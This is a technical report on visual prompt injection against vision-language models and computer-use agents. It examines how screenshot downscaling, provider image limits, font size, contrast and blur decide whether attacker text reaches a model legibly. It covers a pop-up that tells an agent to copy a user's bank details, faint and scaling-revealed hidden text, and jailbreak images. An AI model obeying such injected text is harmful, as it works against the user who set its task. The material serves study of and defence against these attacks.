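# How screenshot resolution, downscaling and text legibility affect visual prompt injection

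## Visual prompt injection and the path from screen to model

In a visual prompt injection attack, an attacker writes instructions into something an AI system will receive as an image, such as a web page or a scanned form, so that the system follows them instead of doing the task its user set. The attack works only if the system can read the text, which depends on how many pixels each letter has when the image reaches the model. Software usually shrinks a screenshot before the model processes it, and this can make the attacker's text illegible. Shrinking can also reveal text that was hard or impossible to read at full size, if the attacker designed the image that way.

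These systems run on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text or actions. An agent is a program that connects such a model to tools and lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, which explains how to let Claude models operate a desktop, describes the usual cycle. The user states a task, and the model requests an action, such as a click or a screenshot. The developer's application performs the action and sends back the result. This repeats until the model requests no further actions.

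Some agents never receive a picture of the page. OpenAI offers developers one set of tools that works through screenshots and another that lets the model read the page's text. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a set of 306 tests of visual prompt injection, also distinguishes computer-use agents, which can open files and run commands on the user's machine, from browser-use agents, which stay inside web pages. For questions of text size and contrast, this distinction matters less than how the agent receives the page, because an agent that parses HTML gets the same characters whether the browser draws them forty pixels high or four. The injected text in *VPI-Bench* is in the HTML as well as on the screen, so a high score for an HTML-reading agent is not evidence that the text was legible as an image.

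In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in material the agent encounters while working. In a visual prompt injection, that material is an image. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, where the user supplies the harmful goal and the image helps get it past the model's safety training. In an injection, the user makes an honest request, and the attacker's text has to compete with it.

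In one example from *VPI-Bench*, a user gives an agent an ordinary task, buying glasses at the lowest price, and leaves it to work alone. A seller who controls only a shop page on the site has added a pop-up with instructions for the agent to find a file with the user's bank details and copy them into a form. The seller does not know who the user is or which agent will visit. A person watching would probably notice the pop-up. Cao and colleagues built replicas of five services, including Amazon and Booking.com, and planted mock files in a sandbox so that they could see what each agent did.

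Studies report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack trials in which the attacker reaches the goal, but they define that goal differently. Cao and colleagues count the trials in which the agent attempted the malicious task and those in which it finished, with three language models voting on each from the record of the run. They report that attacks deceived computer-use agents at rates of up to 51% and browser-use agents at up to 100% on certain platforms. Chen and colleagues require a disclosure of private information or a correctly formed command to a tool. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, count an attack as successful when a model reports the hidden instruction from a shrunken copy of an image but not from the full-size one. Their definition doesn't require the model to act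 on the instruction, so their rates cannot be compared with the others.

### From the screen to the model

The model usually receives a different image of the shopping page from the one a person sees. The *presentation view* is the image as a person sees it, before any resizing for the model. The *model view* is the image that reaches the model's vision encoder after all resizing. The vision encoder turns pixels into numbers the rest of the model can use. A screenshot can change size at four points between the two views.

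When the browser or operating system draws a page, the page zoom and display settings determine how many pixels each letter starts with. High-density screens use several physical pixels for each unit of layout. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) notes that macOS screenshots often have twice the resolution of the screen's own coordinates. Two users with the same page open can therefore produce screenshots of quite different sizes.

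Next, the agent software captures the screen and may resize the screenshot. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate media-editing programs, is a typical example. Its software for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model resizes each screenshot within a fixed pixel budget, keeping its proportions and rounding its width and height to multiples of 32 pixels. The software then converts the model's click positions back to screen positions.

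The provider's interface, through which the application reaches a commercial model, may then resize the image again. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the interface shrinks ordinary images that exceed the model's limits by default, though a developer can ask for an error message instead. Under an older version of the computer-use tools, it also silently shrank oversized screenshots returned to them. With the newest version it rejects those screenshots, so a developer who upgrades has to shrink them and choose the resizing method. OpenAI recommends a setting that preserves the original detail of screenshots, but even then its interface can shrink images that exceed a model's dimension limits.

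In the last step, the model's preprocessor fits the image to a grid of small squares called patches. For Claude, this step adds a blank margin at the right and bottom edges until both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, which does not change the letters. When a team runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its own software does all of the fitting.

The limits differ between models, even those from the same company, so the same pop-up can be legible to one model and illegible to another. Legibility can also change within a single task. Anthropic's tools include a zoom action that captures one region of the screen at full resolution, so an attacker's small text that was blurred in a downscaled full screenshot may become readable if the agent zooms in on that part of the page. Zoom is on by default in the newest toolset and was off by default in the previous version.

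Developers have good reasons to shrink screenshots. Providers bill images by the token, the unit in which models process input, and an agent takes a new screenshot with nearly every action. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens and that a 200,000-token context window can fill up in well under 100 screenshots. More tokens also slow responses over a long session.

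Click accuracy is the other reason, and the two companies' advice on it differs less than it first appears to. Anthropic describes shrinking screenshots in advance as the single most effective improvement a developer can make, but its concern is mainly with images that exceed the limits. When the interface shrinks one of these without the agent software knowing, the model gives click positions for the smaller image and the software applies them to the larger one. Anthropic also warns against very low resolutions, at which small controls lose their detail. OpenAI advises keeping the original detail because it makes clicks more accurate, and scaling down only if the token count gets too high. Both companies base their advice on whether the model can find a button, not on whether it can read small text that a third party has put on the page.

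Anthropic found that the common resizing algorithms gave identical results for clicking and tells developers to use whichever is convenient. That is sensible advice for ordinary screenshots, but it doesn't address images designed around a particular algorithm.

### What an injection needs in order to work

For the seller's pop-up to do harm, four conditions have to hold. The text must be in the image that the agent captures (presence). The model must be able to make out the words in the model view (legibility). It must then act on them, although the user asked for something else (obedience), and the action must succeed (completion). If a study counts completed attacks, its ASR is roughly a product:

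ASR = P(present) × P(legible, if present) × P(obeyed, if legible) × P(completed, if obeyed)

Size and contrast mainly affect how legible text is. Whether text appears in the screenshot at all depends on what the agent scrolls to and what the capture includes. Anthropic mentions drop-down menus that the operating system draws outside the captured browser window, which leaves them visible to a person but not to the model. Size can also affect whether text appears, since large text may run off the screen.

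Whether a model obeys an injected instruction depends on its training, the wording of the injection and the competing task. Chen and colleagues argue that modern VLMs are good at reading text in images but may treat it as data rather than as an instruction. In their tests, earlier methods that write a conventional injected instruction into the image succeeded at most 18% of the time against commercial models. Their own method, which phrases the text differently and refines it over repeated attempts, succeeded at least 47% of the time. Changing only the phrasing raised the average success rate of a single attempt to trigger a tool from 8.7% to 31.7%. A failed attack therefore does not always mean that the text was too small to read.

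An agent can try to carry out an injected instruction and fail for simple technical reasons. A tool call with one misspelled argument does nothing, and an agent without access to the file system cannot fetch the bank details even if it tries. Cao and colleagues count attempts and successes separately, which helps distinguish these failures from refusals.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents reported hidden instructions far more often than they acted on them. They placed images containing the instructions on web pages and recorded how often an agent reported the instruction and how often it took an action the attacker wanted. With Gemini-3-Flash, their images raised the reporting rate from 37.33% with baseline images to 67.67%, and the rate of harmful actions from 2.33% to 4.00%. With GPT-4o, reporting rose from 12.67% to 30.33% and harmful actions from 1.67% to 3.67%. On a set of 300 cases,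 the increase in harmful actions is about five or six runs for each model, too few to say much about the size of the effect.

The product is still an approximation. In the baseline runs with GPT-4o, the agent took a harmful action in 1.67% of cases, but it both took a harmful action and reported the hidden text in only 1.00%. Experimenters can measure legibility by what the model writes out when asked, but an agent can also pick up part of a message without reporting it, or click an attacker's button by accident.

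### Text that disappears and text that appears

When software shrinks an image, each new pixel replaces several old ones. The strokes of small letters blur into the gaps between them, and thin grey lines on white become paler. Past some point the model can no longer read the words. The seller's pop-up then fails, and a test that records only the outcome counts this as the agent resisting the instruction, even though the agent never received it in readable form.

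Downscaling can also make hidden text legible, but the image has to be designed for it. Zhao and colleagues generated scenes full of fine texture, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, with letter shapes worked into them. At full size, the texture interferes with reading the letters. Severe shrinking averages the texture away and leaves the coarser pattern, which a model can then read. Other images exploit the way a resizing algorithm selects and weights source pixels, and researchers demonstrated this attack against production systems in 2025. A reviewer who checks the original picture may find nothing wrong with it, and a log that stores screenshots before resizing will not show the text the agent acted on.

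Attackers can also use two simpler kinds of injected text. Visible text, like the seller's pop-up, relies on nobody watching the screen, while faint text relies on the model picking up contrast that a person overlooks. Chaikin and Sahib reported the faint-text problem in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a disclosure from the browser company Brave. Olejnik explains that when a Comet user takes a screenshot of a page and asks the assistant about it, text recognition extracts the barely visible words, and the assistant treats them as if the user had typed them. The workable range of contrast is narrow, because the text must be too faint for a person to notice but strong enough for the model to read after the image is shrunk.

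Some research studies visual attacks that contain no text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) distinguishes injections made of words and symbols from noise that an attacker optimises using a model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. This noise has no text to read, so legibility is not a factor, and resizing affects it in other ways. It can control a model whose internal workings the attacker has, but Chen and colleagues found that the existing attacks they tried to transfer to other models succeeded in 0% of cases. They suggest that pushing an unfamiliar model towards one exact answer is much harder than fooling an image classifier, because a classifier chooses among K labels, whereas a model with a vocabulary of N tokens can produce N^L different answers of length L. This report covers text that a model has to read, so it leaves out gradient-optimised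 noise.

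## How resizing changes the size of text the model receives

Three things determine how large a letter is when it reaches the model: the font size in the page's code, the density of the screen, and how much software shrinks the screenshot. Multiplying them gives the effective text size, in pixels of the model view:

effective text size = CSS font size × device pixel ratio × scale factor

The *CSS font size* is the text size set in the page's style sheet. It is measured in CSS pixels, which are units of layout rather than physical pixels on the screen. The *device pixel ratio* is the number of physical pixels along one side of a CSS pixel. It is 1 on an ordinary monitor and often 2 on a high-density one, and zooming in on a page in the browser raises it. The *scale factor* is the width of the model view divided by the width of the captured image.

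Font size includes room for tall letters and the tails of letters such as g, so a lower-case x is about half as high as the formula's result. Studies of small text may measure either font size or the height of a lower-case x, so their thresholds are hard to compare exactly.

Providers limit image size in several ways, and the strictest limit sets the scale factor. For a captured image W pixels wide and H pixels high:

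scale factor = min(1, L ÷ longer side, S ÷ shorter side, √(P ÷ (W × H)))

L, S and P are the model's limits on an image's long side, short side and total number of pixels. Most providers set only one or two of these limits, and the terms for the others are left out. The formula includes a 1 because these services don't enlarge small images, and a square root because halving both sides of an image leaves a quarter of its pixels.

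Suppose the seller's pop-up uses 14-pixel text, and the only limit on the image is a long side of 1,568 pixels. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide with a device pixel ratio of 1, the scale factor is 1,568 ÷ 2,560, or about 0.61, so the model receives text about 8.6 pixels high. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide with a device pixel ratio of 2, the browser draws the text 28 pixels high. The scale factor is about 0.41, so the model receives text about 11.4 pixels high.

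The second screenshot's text is larger when it reaches the model, even though that screenshot is shrunk more. A higher device pixel ratio enlarges the text and the screenshot equally, so it has no effect on the final text size once a limit forces a resize. That size then depends on the page's width in CSS pixels. The first page is 2,560 CSS pixels wide and the second is 1,920, and 14 × 1,568 ÷ 1,920 gives the same 11.4. The pop-up is therefore harder for the model to read when the layout is wider, and a sharper screen does not help.

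### Limits that the providers publish

Anthropic's *Vision* guide, as of November 2026, divides Claude models into two tiers. Claude 4.7 and later models accept images with a long side of up to 2,576 pixels and up to 4,784 visual tokens. For all other models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Each token covers a patch of 28 × 28 pixels, so the token limit is a limit on area. According to Anthropic, the token limit determines the final size of nearly all screenshots, and the long-side limit does so only for elongated images. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot becomes 1456 × 819 on the lower tier, although the long-side limit alone would allow 1568 × 882.

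These limits change the worked example. On the older tier, the 14-pixel text is reduced to 8.0 pixels from the first screen and 10.6 from the second, assuming both have the usual 16:9 shape. On the newer tier, a 2560 × 1440 screenshot needs exactly 4,784 tokens, so it is not resized and the text stays at 14 pixels. The text from the second screen is 18.8 pixels.

OpenAI lets developers choose a detail level for each image, but the same level can have different effects on different models. For GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI described it in October 2026, "original" keeps the screenshot's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, "high" allows 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and "low" fits the image into a square of 512 × 512 pixels. The default, "auto", works like "original" on GPT-6 Astra and like "high" on GPT-5.4. A developer who moves from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra without setting a detail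 level therefore gives the model larger text, including any text an attacker has put in the screenshot.

For older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the interface by default fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square, then shrinks it again if the shorter side still exceeds 768 pixels. Ordinary screenshots therefore shrink much more than the 2,048-pixel limit suggests.

An interface may also reject an image that exceeds a limit instead of resizing it. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 image sent to GPT-5.6 needs 35,344 patches. At the "original" setting, the interface rejects the image because it exceeds the limit of 30,000 patches per image, while at "high" it shrinks the image to 2,500 patches. An injection test would produce a result only at "high", where 14-pixel text would shrink to under 4 pixels.

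Google publishes token budgets for its Gemini models, but these don't translate directly into pixels. As of October 2026, Google's *Media resolution* page lists 280 tokens per image at "low", 560 at "medium", 1,120 at "high" and 2,240 at "ultra_high" for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. The default is 1,120, and Google recommends the highest level for computer use. If each token covers a fixed area of the picture, doubling the budget makes text about 41% taller, but the text's height in pixels remains unknown.

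Google's *Image understanding* page, from May 2026, gives an older but more specific rule. It divides larger images into tiles of 768 × 768 pixels, using a crop size of roughly two-thirds of the image's shorter side. For a 2560 × 1440 screenshot, the crop size would be 960 pixels, giving six crops. If Google then shrinks each crop to 768 pixels, the 14-pixel text would reach the model at about 11.2 pixels. Google does not explain how this rule relates to the newer token budgets, so the figure is only a guess for current models.

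The table gives the effective size of 14-pixel text under each documented limit, calculated for full-screen captures.

| Model and setting | Documented limit and date | 2560 × 1440, ratio 1 | 3840 × 2160, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 px long side; 4,784 tokens (November 2026) | 14.0 px | 18.8 px |
| Other Claude models | 1,568 px long side; 1,568 tokens (November 2026) | 8.0 px | 10.6 px |
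| GPT-6 Astra, original or auto | 65,535 px per side (October 2026) | 14.0 px | 28.0 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 2,500 patches (October 2026) | 11.5 px | 15.3 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 512 px (October 2026) | 2.8 px | 3.7 px |
| GPT-5.4, high or auto | 2,048 px long side; 2,500 patches (October 2026) | 11.2 px | 14.9 px |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, high or auto | 2,048 px long side; 768 px short side (October 2026) | 7.5 px | 10.0 px |
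| Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 | 280 to 2,240 tokens (October 2026) | unknown | unknown |

### When the application shrinks the screenshot first

These figures are maximum text sizes, because the agent software may shrink the screenshot before sending it. For its newest computer-use tools, Anthropic provides sample code that limits the long side to 1,568 pixels and the whole image to 1.15 million pixels. An agent that uses this code shrinks a 2560 × 1440 screenshot to about 1429 × 804, reducing the 14-pixel text to 7.8 pixels. Claude Opus 5.5, which uses these tools, would accept the same screenshot at full size. Two agents with the same model and screen can therefore receive text that differs almost twofold in size.

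Anthropic recommends display sizes of 1280 × 800 or 1366 × 768 for web applications. Both fit within the sample code's limits, so text keeps its original size. A researcher who follows this advice will test injections with text 14 pixels high, but the same text may reach the model at about 8 pixels when a user runs the agent on a large monitor.

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a June 2026 guide to its coding program Claude Code, gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, whose screenshots Claude Code shrinks from 3456 × 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 × 887. With a device pixel ratio of 2, 14-pixel text arrives at about 11.1 pixels. Users cannot change the target size, and Anthropic advises them to enlarge the text in the application if Claude can't read it.

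The sample code in Google's *Computer use* guide returns each screenshot without setting a resolution. Unless the computer-use tool changes the default, an agent built on this code gets half the token budget that Google recommends for computer use. The developer may not notice, because Gemini gives click positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000 whatever the image size, so clicks can still land in the right place when shrinking has blurred small text.

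### How shrinking weakens a stroke

An output pixel wider than a stroke averages the stroke with some of the background, so thinner strokes become paler.

Shrinking an image from 2,560 to 1,568 pixels wide makes each output pixel cover about 1.63 source pixels horizontally. If a black vertical stroke one source pixel wide falls wholly within one output pixel, it fills 61% of it. On a white page, simple averaging gives that pixel a value of 99, which is dark grey on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. If the stroke falls evenly across two output pixels, each gets a value of 177, and the sharp black line becomes a pale band two pixels wide.

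If a stroke's width w, in pixels, is smaller than the downscaling ratio r, the stroke keeps at most w ÷ r of its contrast. On the 3,840-pixel screen, the browser draws the same stroke two pixels wide and the ratio is 2.45, so the stroke keeps at most 82% of its contrast.

Faint text starts with less contrast. A pale grey stroke with a value of 205 differs from the white page by 50 levels. After the same reduction from 2,560 to 1,568 pixels, the difference is about 31 levels at best, and 15 if the stroke straddles two pixels.

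Shrinking also closes the gaps between strokes. If a letter m has strokes and gaps one pixel wide and the software halves the image, each output pixel covers one black column and one white column, so the letter becomes a uniform grey block. Enlarging the image again does not restore the letter, because the difference between stroke and gap is lost.

Resizing software uses various resampling kernels, which weight the source pixels differently, so the exact grey values vary. Many image-scaling attacks exploit kernels that skip pixels instead of averaging them. The size formula also leaves out the effects of compression. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read, especially when software compresses the image more than once.

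### Patches, tiles and zoom

Smaller text also puts more characters in each patch. If a character is about half as wide as the font size and line spacing is 1.5 times the font size, a Claude patch of 28 × 28 pixels holds about 5 characters of 14-pixel text but about 16 of 8-pixel text. The model must then represent about three times as many characters with the same number of tokens.

Google's *Vision understanding* guide (August 2026) explains this step for Gemma 4, an open-weight model. The developer picks a budget of 70 to 1,120 tokens. The software resizes the image to at most nine patches per token in the budget, and the model averages each 3 × 3 block of patches into one token. A budget of 280 tokens, for example, permits 2,520 patches. This averaging happens inside the model, on its numerical representation of the patches, so it doesn't blur the letters the way resizing does. Someone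 checking a logged copy of the resized image therefore can't see what the averaging discards.

Cutting an image into tiles preserves detail only if it happens before the image is shrunk. OpenAI's older models count 512-pixel tiles after the interface has shrunk the screenshot, so the tiles affect the price but don't restore lost detail. Gemma 3 normally works at 896 × 896 pixels. If a 2,560-pixel-wide screenshot were shrunk to that width and kept its proportions, 14-pixel text would be about 4.9 pixels high. For larger images, Google offers a "pan-and-scan" option that lets the model process separate parts at a higher resolution.

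If an agent on a 2560 × 1440 screen zooms in on a region 1,280 pixels wide, the region fits within the usual limits and the 14-pixel text reaches the model at full size. According to Anthropic, Claude zooms in when a question concerns small text or a particular element it cannot read, such as a file name or button label, and is less likely to do so when the question is about the whole screen. An agent comparing prices may therefore never zoom in on the seller's pop-up. Text next to a price or button that the agent has to inspect is more likely to reach the model at full size.

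### How small a text models can read

The best current models can read clean text about five pixels high. *Hawkeye* (2026), which introduces models trained for illegible text, compares many VLMs on computer-generated text of different sizes. Most of the commercial models and every Qwen3-VL model kept at least 90% character accuracy down to about 5 pixels. Older or weaker models needed larger text to reach that accuracy: 6.0 pixels for GPT-4.1, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. Nearly all the differences between models disappeared from 7 pixels upwards. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra got only 27% of characters right and GPT-5 got 11%.

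By that measure, the seller's 14-pixel text would stay readable under most of the limits in the table. GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting would make it unreadable, and GPT-4o's resizing would bring it close to the threshold on the larger layout. Smaller print, such as a 9-pixel footnote, would fall below the threshold on several models.

However, 90% character accuracy may be too low for an attack that depends on exact text. If errors were independent, the model would copy a 40-character web address correctly less than 2% of the time. Ordinary words are easier because the model can infer a missing letter from the rest of the sentence. An injection that asks for a simple click might therefore work at a text size where one that needs an exact address fails.

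Text in photographs needs far more pixels than clean text to be legible to a model. In *Hawkeye*, accuracy on blurry real-world scenes began to fall when the mean text height dropped to around 20 pixels, four times the limit for clean text. A web page can contain both kinds, since a seller may put words in a product photo as well as in a pop-up. Text in a shrunken screenshot may fall between the two, because it is computer-generated but blurred by resizing.

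Models often produce words even when they cannot read the text in an image, so a plausible answer does not prove that the model could read it. On the same blurry scenes, the 4-billion-parameter model on which Hawkeye builds inserted 1.83 extra words for every word actually present, and the trained version still inserted 0.80. Conventional text-recognition programs are a poor substitute for testing the model itself, because text they cannot read may still be legible to a VLM. EasyOCR and Tesseract scored 0.296 and 0.162 on a scale where the trained model scored 0.728.

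Thresholds are higher in other tests. In *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the text it needed to answer a question in 49% of cases at a character height of 9 pixels and 86% at 15 pixels. The 5-pixel limit for the same model family in *Hawkeye* is based on a different measure, the number of correct characters in clean generated text. Layout and the amount of text in the image may also contribute to the difference.

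The same experiments measured recognising text separately from using it. At 15 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from the image and 79% from its own transcript of that image. Its accuracy from the image reached 81% only at 24 pixels, which took 2.6 times as many visual tokens. Recognition at 15 pixels rose from 62% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 88% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the gap between recognising and using text stayed between about 11 and 14 points. A model may therefore be able to copy out an injected instruction at a size where it would still make mistakes in following it. These experiments used questions rather than injections, so they don't show how large that effect is for an attack.

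Many studies report relative resolution or print density instead of the height of the text in pixels. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that most models stayed accurate when images shrank to half size, but their accuracy fell sharply below that. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) compared 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch (DPI) and found that low resolution harmed both text recognition and the reasoning that depends on it. Text height in pixels is the point size multiplied by the DPI and divided by 72, so 12-point type is about 8 pixels high at 50 DPI and 33 pixels at 200. A 40-pixel headline is still readable at half size but 10-pixel text may not be, so relative resolution alone is not enough to tell whether a model could read an injection.

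Making text larger does not always help. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which gives models questions as images of text, found that type of 32 to 48 points usually worked best. Larger type brought no further gain or slightly lowered scores because it changed the layout. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models could identify a text's font, size and colour. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash did best at the original resolution. Doubling the resolution lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and reducing it to a quarter of the original lowered both models' accuracy by more than 12 points. Models named the colour correctly over 97% of the time at every resolution, even when they could only guess the font size. Naming a text's colour is a different task from reading its words, so this is weak evidence about legibility.

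Typeface also matters, though the studies differ on how much. *Same Content, Different Answers* reports that most models performed consistently across font families. *Reading, Not Thinking* found differences of up to 47 percentage points, with a handwriting font performing worst. The ordinary fonts on most web pages probably cause fewer problems, but a threshold for one typeface may not hold for another.

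All of these experiments test models on reading or answering questions, and none tests an agent on a full task. An agent has more chances to read the text if it scrolls, zooms or takes another screenshot, but it also has more on its screen to attend to. The thresholds could therefore be too high or too low for real use.

### The same font size in two screenshots

Suppose a tester adds 12-pixel text to the shop page and sends GPT-4o two screenshots of it, both at a device pixel ratio of 1. The first is from a 1280 × 800 pixel browser window, and the short-side limit shrinks its text to 11.5 pixels. The second is from a 2560 × 1440 window, and its text shrinks to 6.4 pixels. *Hawkeye* puts the legibility limit for GPT-4o at 7.2 pixels, so the model should read the first screenshot easily and make frequent errors in the second. If the tester records only the original font size, the records will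 not show this difference in the size of the text the model received.

The way the agent captures the page can have an even larger effect. Some tools capture the whole page in one picture instead of just the visible part. If that picture is 1,280 pixels wide and 6,000 pixels high, the long-side limit for older Claude models reduces 14-pixel text to under 4 pixels. In a screenshot of only the visible part of the same window, the text would arrive at full size.

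Effective text size explains both of these cases, but not everything. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured the smallest text that models could read on canvases of different sizes, setting the threshold at the size where they read half of the text correctly. This threshold was 6 pixels or less for every model on the smallest canvas and grew on the larger ones, mostly because the services shrank them. If shrinking were the whole explanation, measuring text size in the tokens the model receives would give the same threshold on every canvas. This was nearly true for a Claude Sonnet model and one setting of OpenAI's Sol, for which the largest threshold was 25% to 40% above the smallest.

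A Qwen model behaved differently. Its smallest readable text grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across the three smaller canvases, even though its host did not resize them. Text 7 pixels high would be legible to this model in a small image but not in a larger one. The experiment does not show why. In an injection test, a legibility threshold measured on a small image may therefore be too low for a full screenshot, even when the letters have the same number of pixels.

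## Text size, contrast and attack success in experiments

Several experiments have measured how attack success changes with text size and contrast, and in most of them success rises steeply over the smallest text sizes. Results differ at larger sizes. In one experiment, text 10 pixels high works as well as text 28 pixels high, but in another, the success rate against a Claude model is still rising well above 10 pixels.

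### Jailbreaks at twelve font sizes

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) took 1,000 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, a public set of prompts for testing model safety. They drew each request in black sans-serif type on a white 1024 × 1024 pixel image, at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They kept only requests that fitted the image at the largest size. They asked four models to follow the instructions in the image. GPT-4o judged an attack successful if the reply contained anything useful to someone with the harmful aim.

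These are jailbreaks with no competing user task, so the results don't show how often a seller's pop-up would divert an agent. But they make the effect of legibility easier to see, because a failed attempt usually means the model either could not read the request or refused it.

| Font size | Share of image width | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
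| 6 px | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 0.8% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 px | 1.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 px | 1.2% | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 px | 2.0% | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 px | 2.7% | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | – | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

ASR rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levels off. The models differ more than tenfold in how often they comply, so the percentages here are relative to each model's own average ASR at 10 pixels and above. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o reached 5% of its average, Claude 7%, Mistral 20% and Qwen 53%. At 8 pixels, GPT-4o and Claude were a little above 50%, and Mistral and Qwen were above 90%.

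Resizing probably explains part of this difference. The researchers accessed GPT-4o through Microsoft Azure. If Azure applied OpenAI's usual rules, it shrank each image to 768 × 768 pixels, which reduced text of 6, 8 and 10 pixels to 4.5, 6 and 7.5 pixels. *Hawkeye* puts GPT-4o's reading limit at 7.2 pixels, almost exactly where the model's ASR levels off. Qwen3-VL-4B ran on the researchers' own server, and an image of this size probably reached the model at full size. The 6-pixel text would then have stayed above the 5-pixel limit that *Hawkeye* found for the Qwen3-VL family.

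This explanation fits Claude less well. Anthropic's published limits allow a 1024-pixel square image at full size, yet Claude's rate with 8-pixel text was only 58% of its average. Either Azure resized the images differently, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs text larger than 8 pixels to read a whole passage.

Even at the best font size, two of the models complied with images much less often than with typed text. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed requests and at most 7.7% of the images. More than half of that gap comes from one group of requests that included strings of odd characters added by an automated method called GCG. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of these when typed and 4.9% as images. A GCG attack depends on exact characters, so misreading them could break it. But Qwen3-VL-4B complied about equally often either way (71.6% and 72.9%), so putting such a string in an image does not always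 disable it.

### Blur, rotation and lower contrast

Balakrishnan and colleagues also changed the 20-pixel images in nine ways. They retested the unaltered images too, and Qwen's rate was 43.4%, compared with 48.2% the first time. Rates can vary this much by chance or through small differences in procedure, so a change of less than about five points is weak evidence of any effect.

Halving the contrast made little difference. Mistral's attack success rate went from 74.5% to 75.4%, Claude's from 18.0% to 14.9% and GPT-4o's from 6.0% to 7.6%. But black text on white starts at the maximum contrast of 255 levels, so halving it still leaves about 127. The test did not cover the differences of 8 to 32 levels that attackers use to hide text from people.

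Heavy blur had the largest effect on most of the models. Claude's ASR fell to 0.7%, Mistral's to 26.7%, Qwen's to 25.2% and GPT-4o's to 2.7%. Moderate blur lowered Qwen's by about five points and the others' by three or less. The mathematics of blurring explains why the step from moderate to heavy matters so much. Under a Gaussian blur of width σ, a pattern of strokes that repeats every p pixels keeps this share of its contrast:

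share kept = exp(−2π²σ² ÷ p²)

In 20-pixel type, the upright strokes of a letter m are about 7 pixels apart. The moderate blur (σ = 2) leaves about 20% of the contrast between the strokes and the gaps, which is enough for a model to use, but the heavy blur (σ = 5) leaves less than 0.01%, so the strokes merge completely. Some coarser structure, such as word lengths, survives and may have helped Mistral and Qwen guess the subject of a request. Under GPT-4o's lenient judging, a useful reply on the right subject would count as a success.

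Shrinking a large image removes detail, as blurring does, but it also leaves fewer patches for each word. A blurred 20-pixel letter still covers as many patches as a sharp one.

Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved ASR for Mistral (74.5% to 37.7%) and Claude (18.0% to 8.3%), and cut Qwen's from 43.4% to 24.9%. GPT-4o's ASR did not change. The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, which is inconsistent with the drop it reports. Rotation matters less for screenshots, where text is nearly always upright, than for a robot's camera.

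### What the embedding correlation measures

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a cheap way to predict which images would succeed without querying the target model. They used embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that items with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each request, they scaled the vectors of the text and of its image to length 1 and measured the distance d between them. For vectors of that length,

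d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. A smaller distance means that the embedding model treats the image as more like the text it contains. With an embedding model called JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41.

Across the twelve font sizes, distance and ASR had a strong negative correlation for all four models, between −0.71 and −0.80 with JinaCLIP and between −0.81 and −0.93 with a Qwen embedding model. The two smallest sizes strongly influence these figures. From 10 pixels upwards, JinaCLIP's distance keeps falling but ASR stays roughly flat. Recalculating the JinaCLIP correlation from the published averages for those ten sizes gives −0.57 for Qwen, close to zero for Mistral, 0.2 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Claude. A positive value means that images closer to their text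 succeeded slightly less often. JinaCLIP's distance therefore separates illegible images from legible ones but poorly predicts which legible image will work best.

Among the altered images, the correlations were again mostly strong, but greater distance did not always go with lower compliance. In JinaCLIP's embeddings, moderately blurred text was farther from the original than text rotated by 30 degrees (1.162 against 1.150), yet Mistral complied with 73.5% of the blurred requests and 37.7% of the rotated ones.

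A follow-up by Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, examined why individual attacks failed. They chose 50 requests that succeeded as typed text with both GPT-4o and Claude but failed with both as degraded images. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o reported that it could not read 35 of the 50 and refused 10. The researchers then altered the images slightly to bring their embeddings closer to those of the typed text. Unreadable cases fell from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded.

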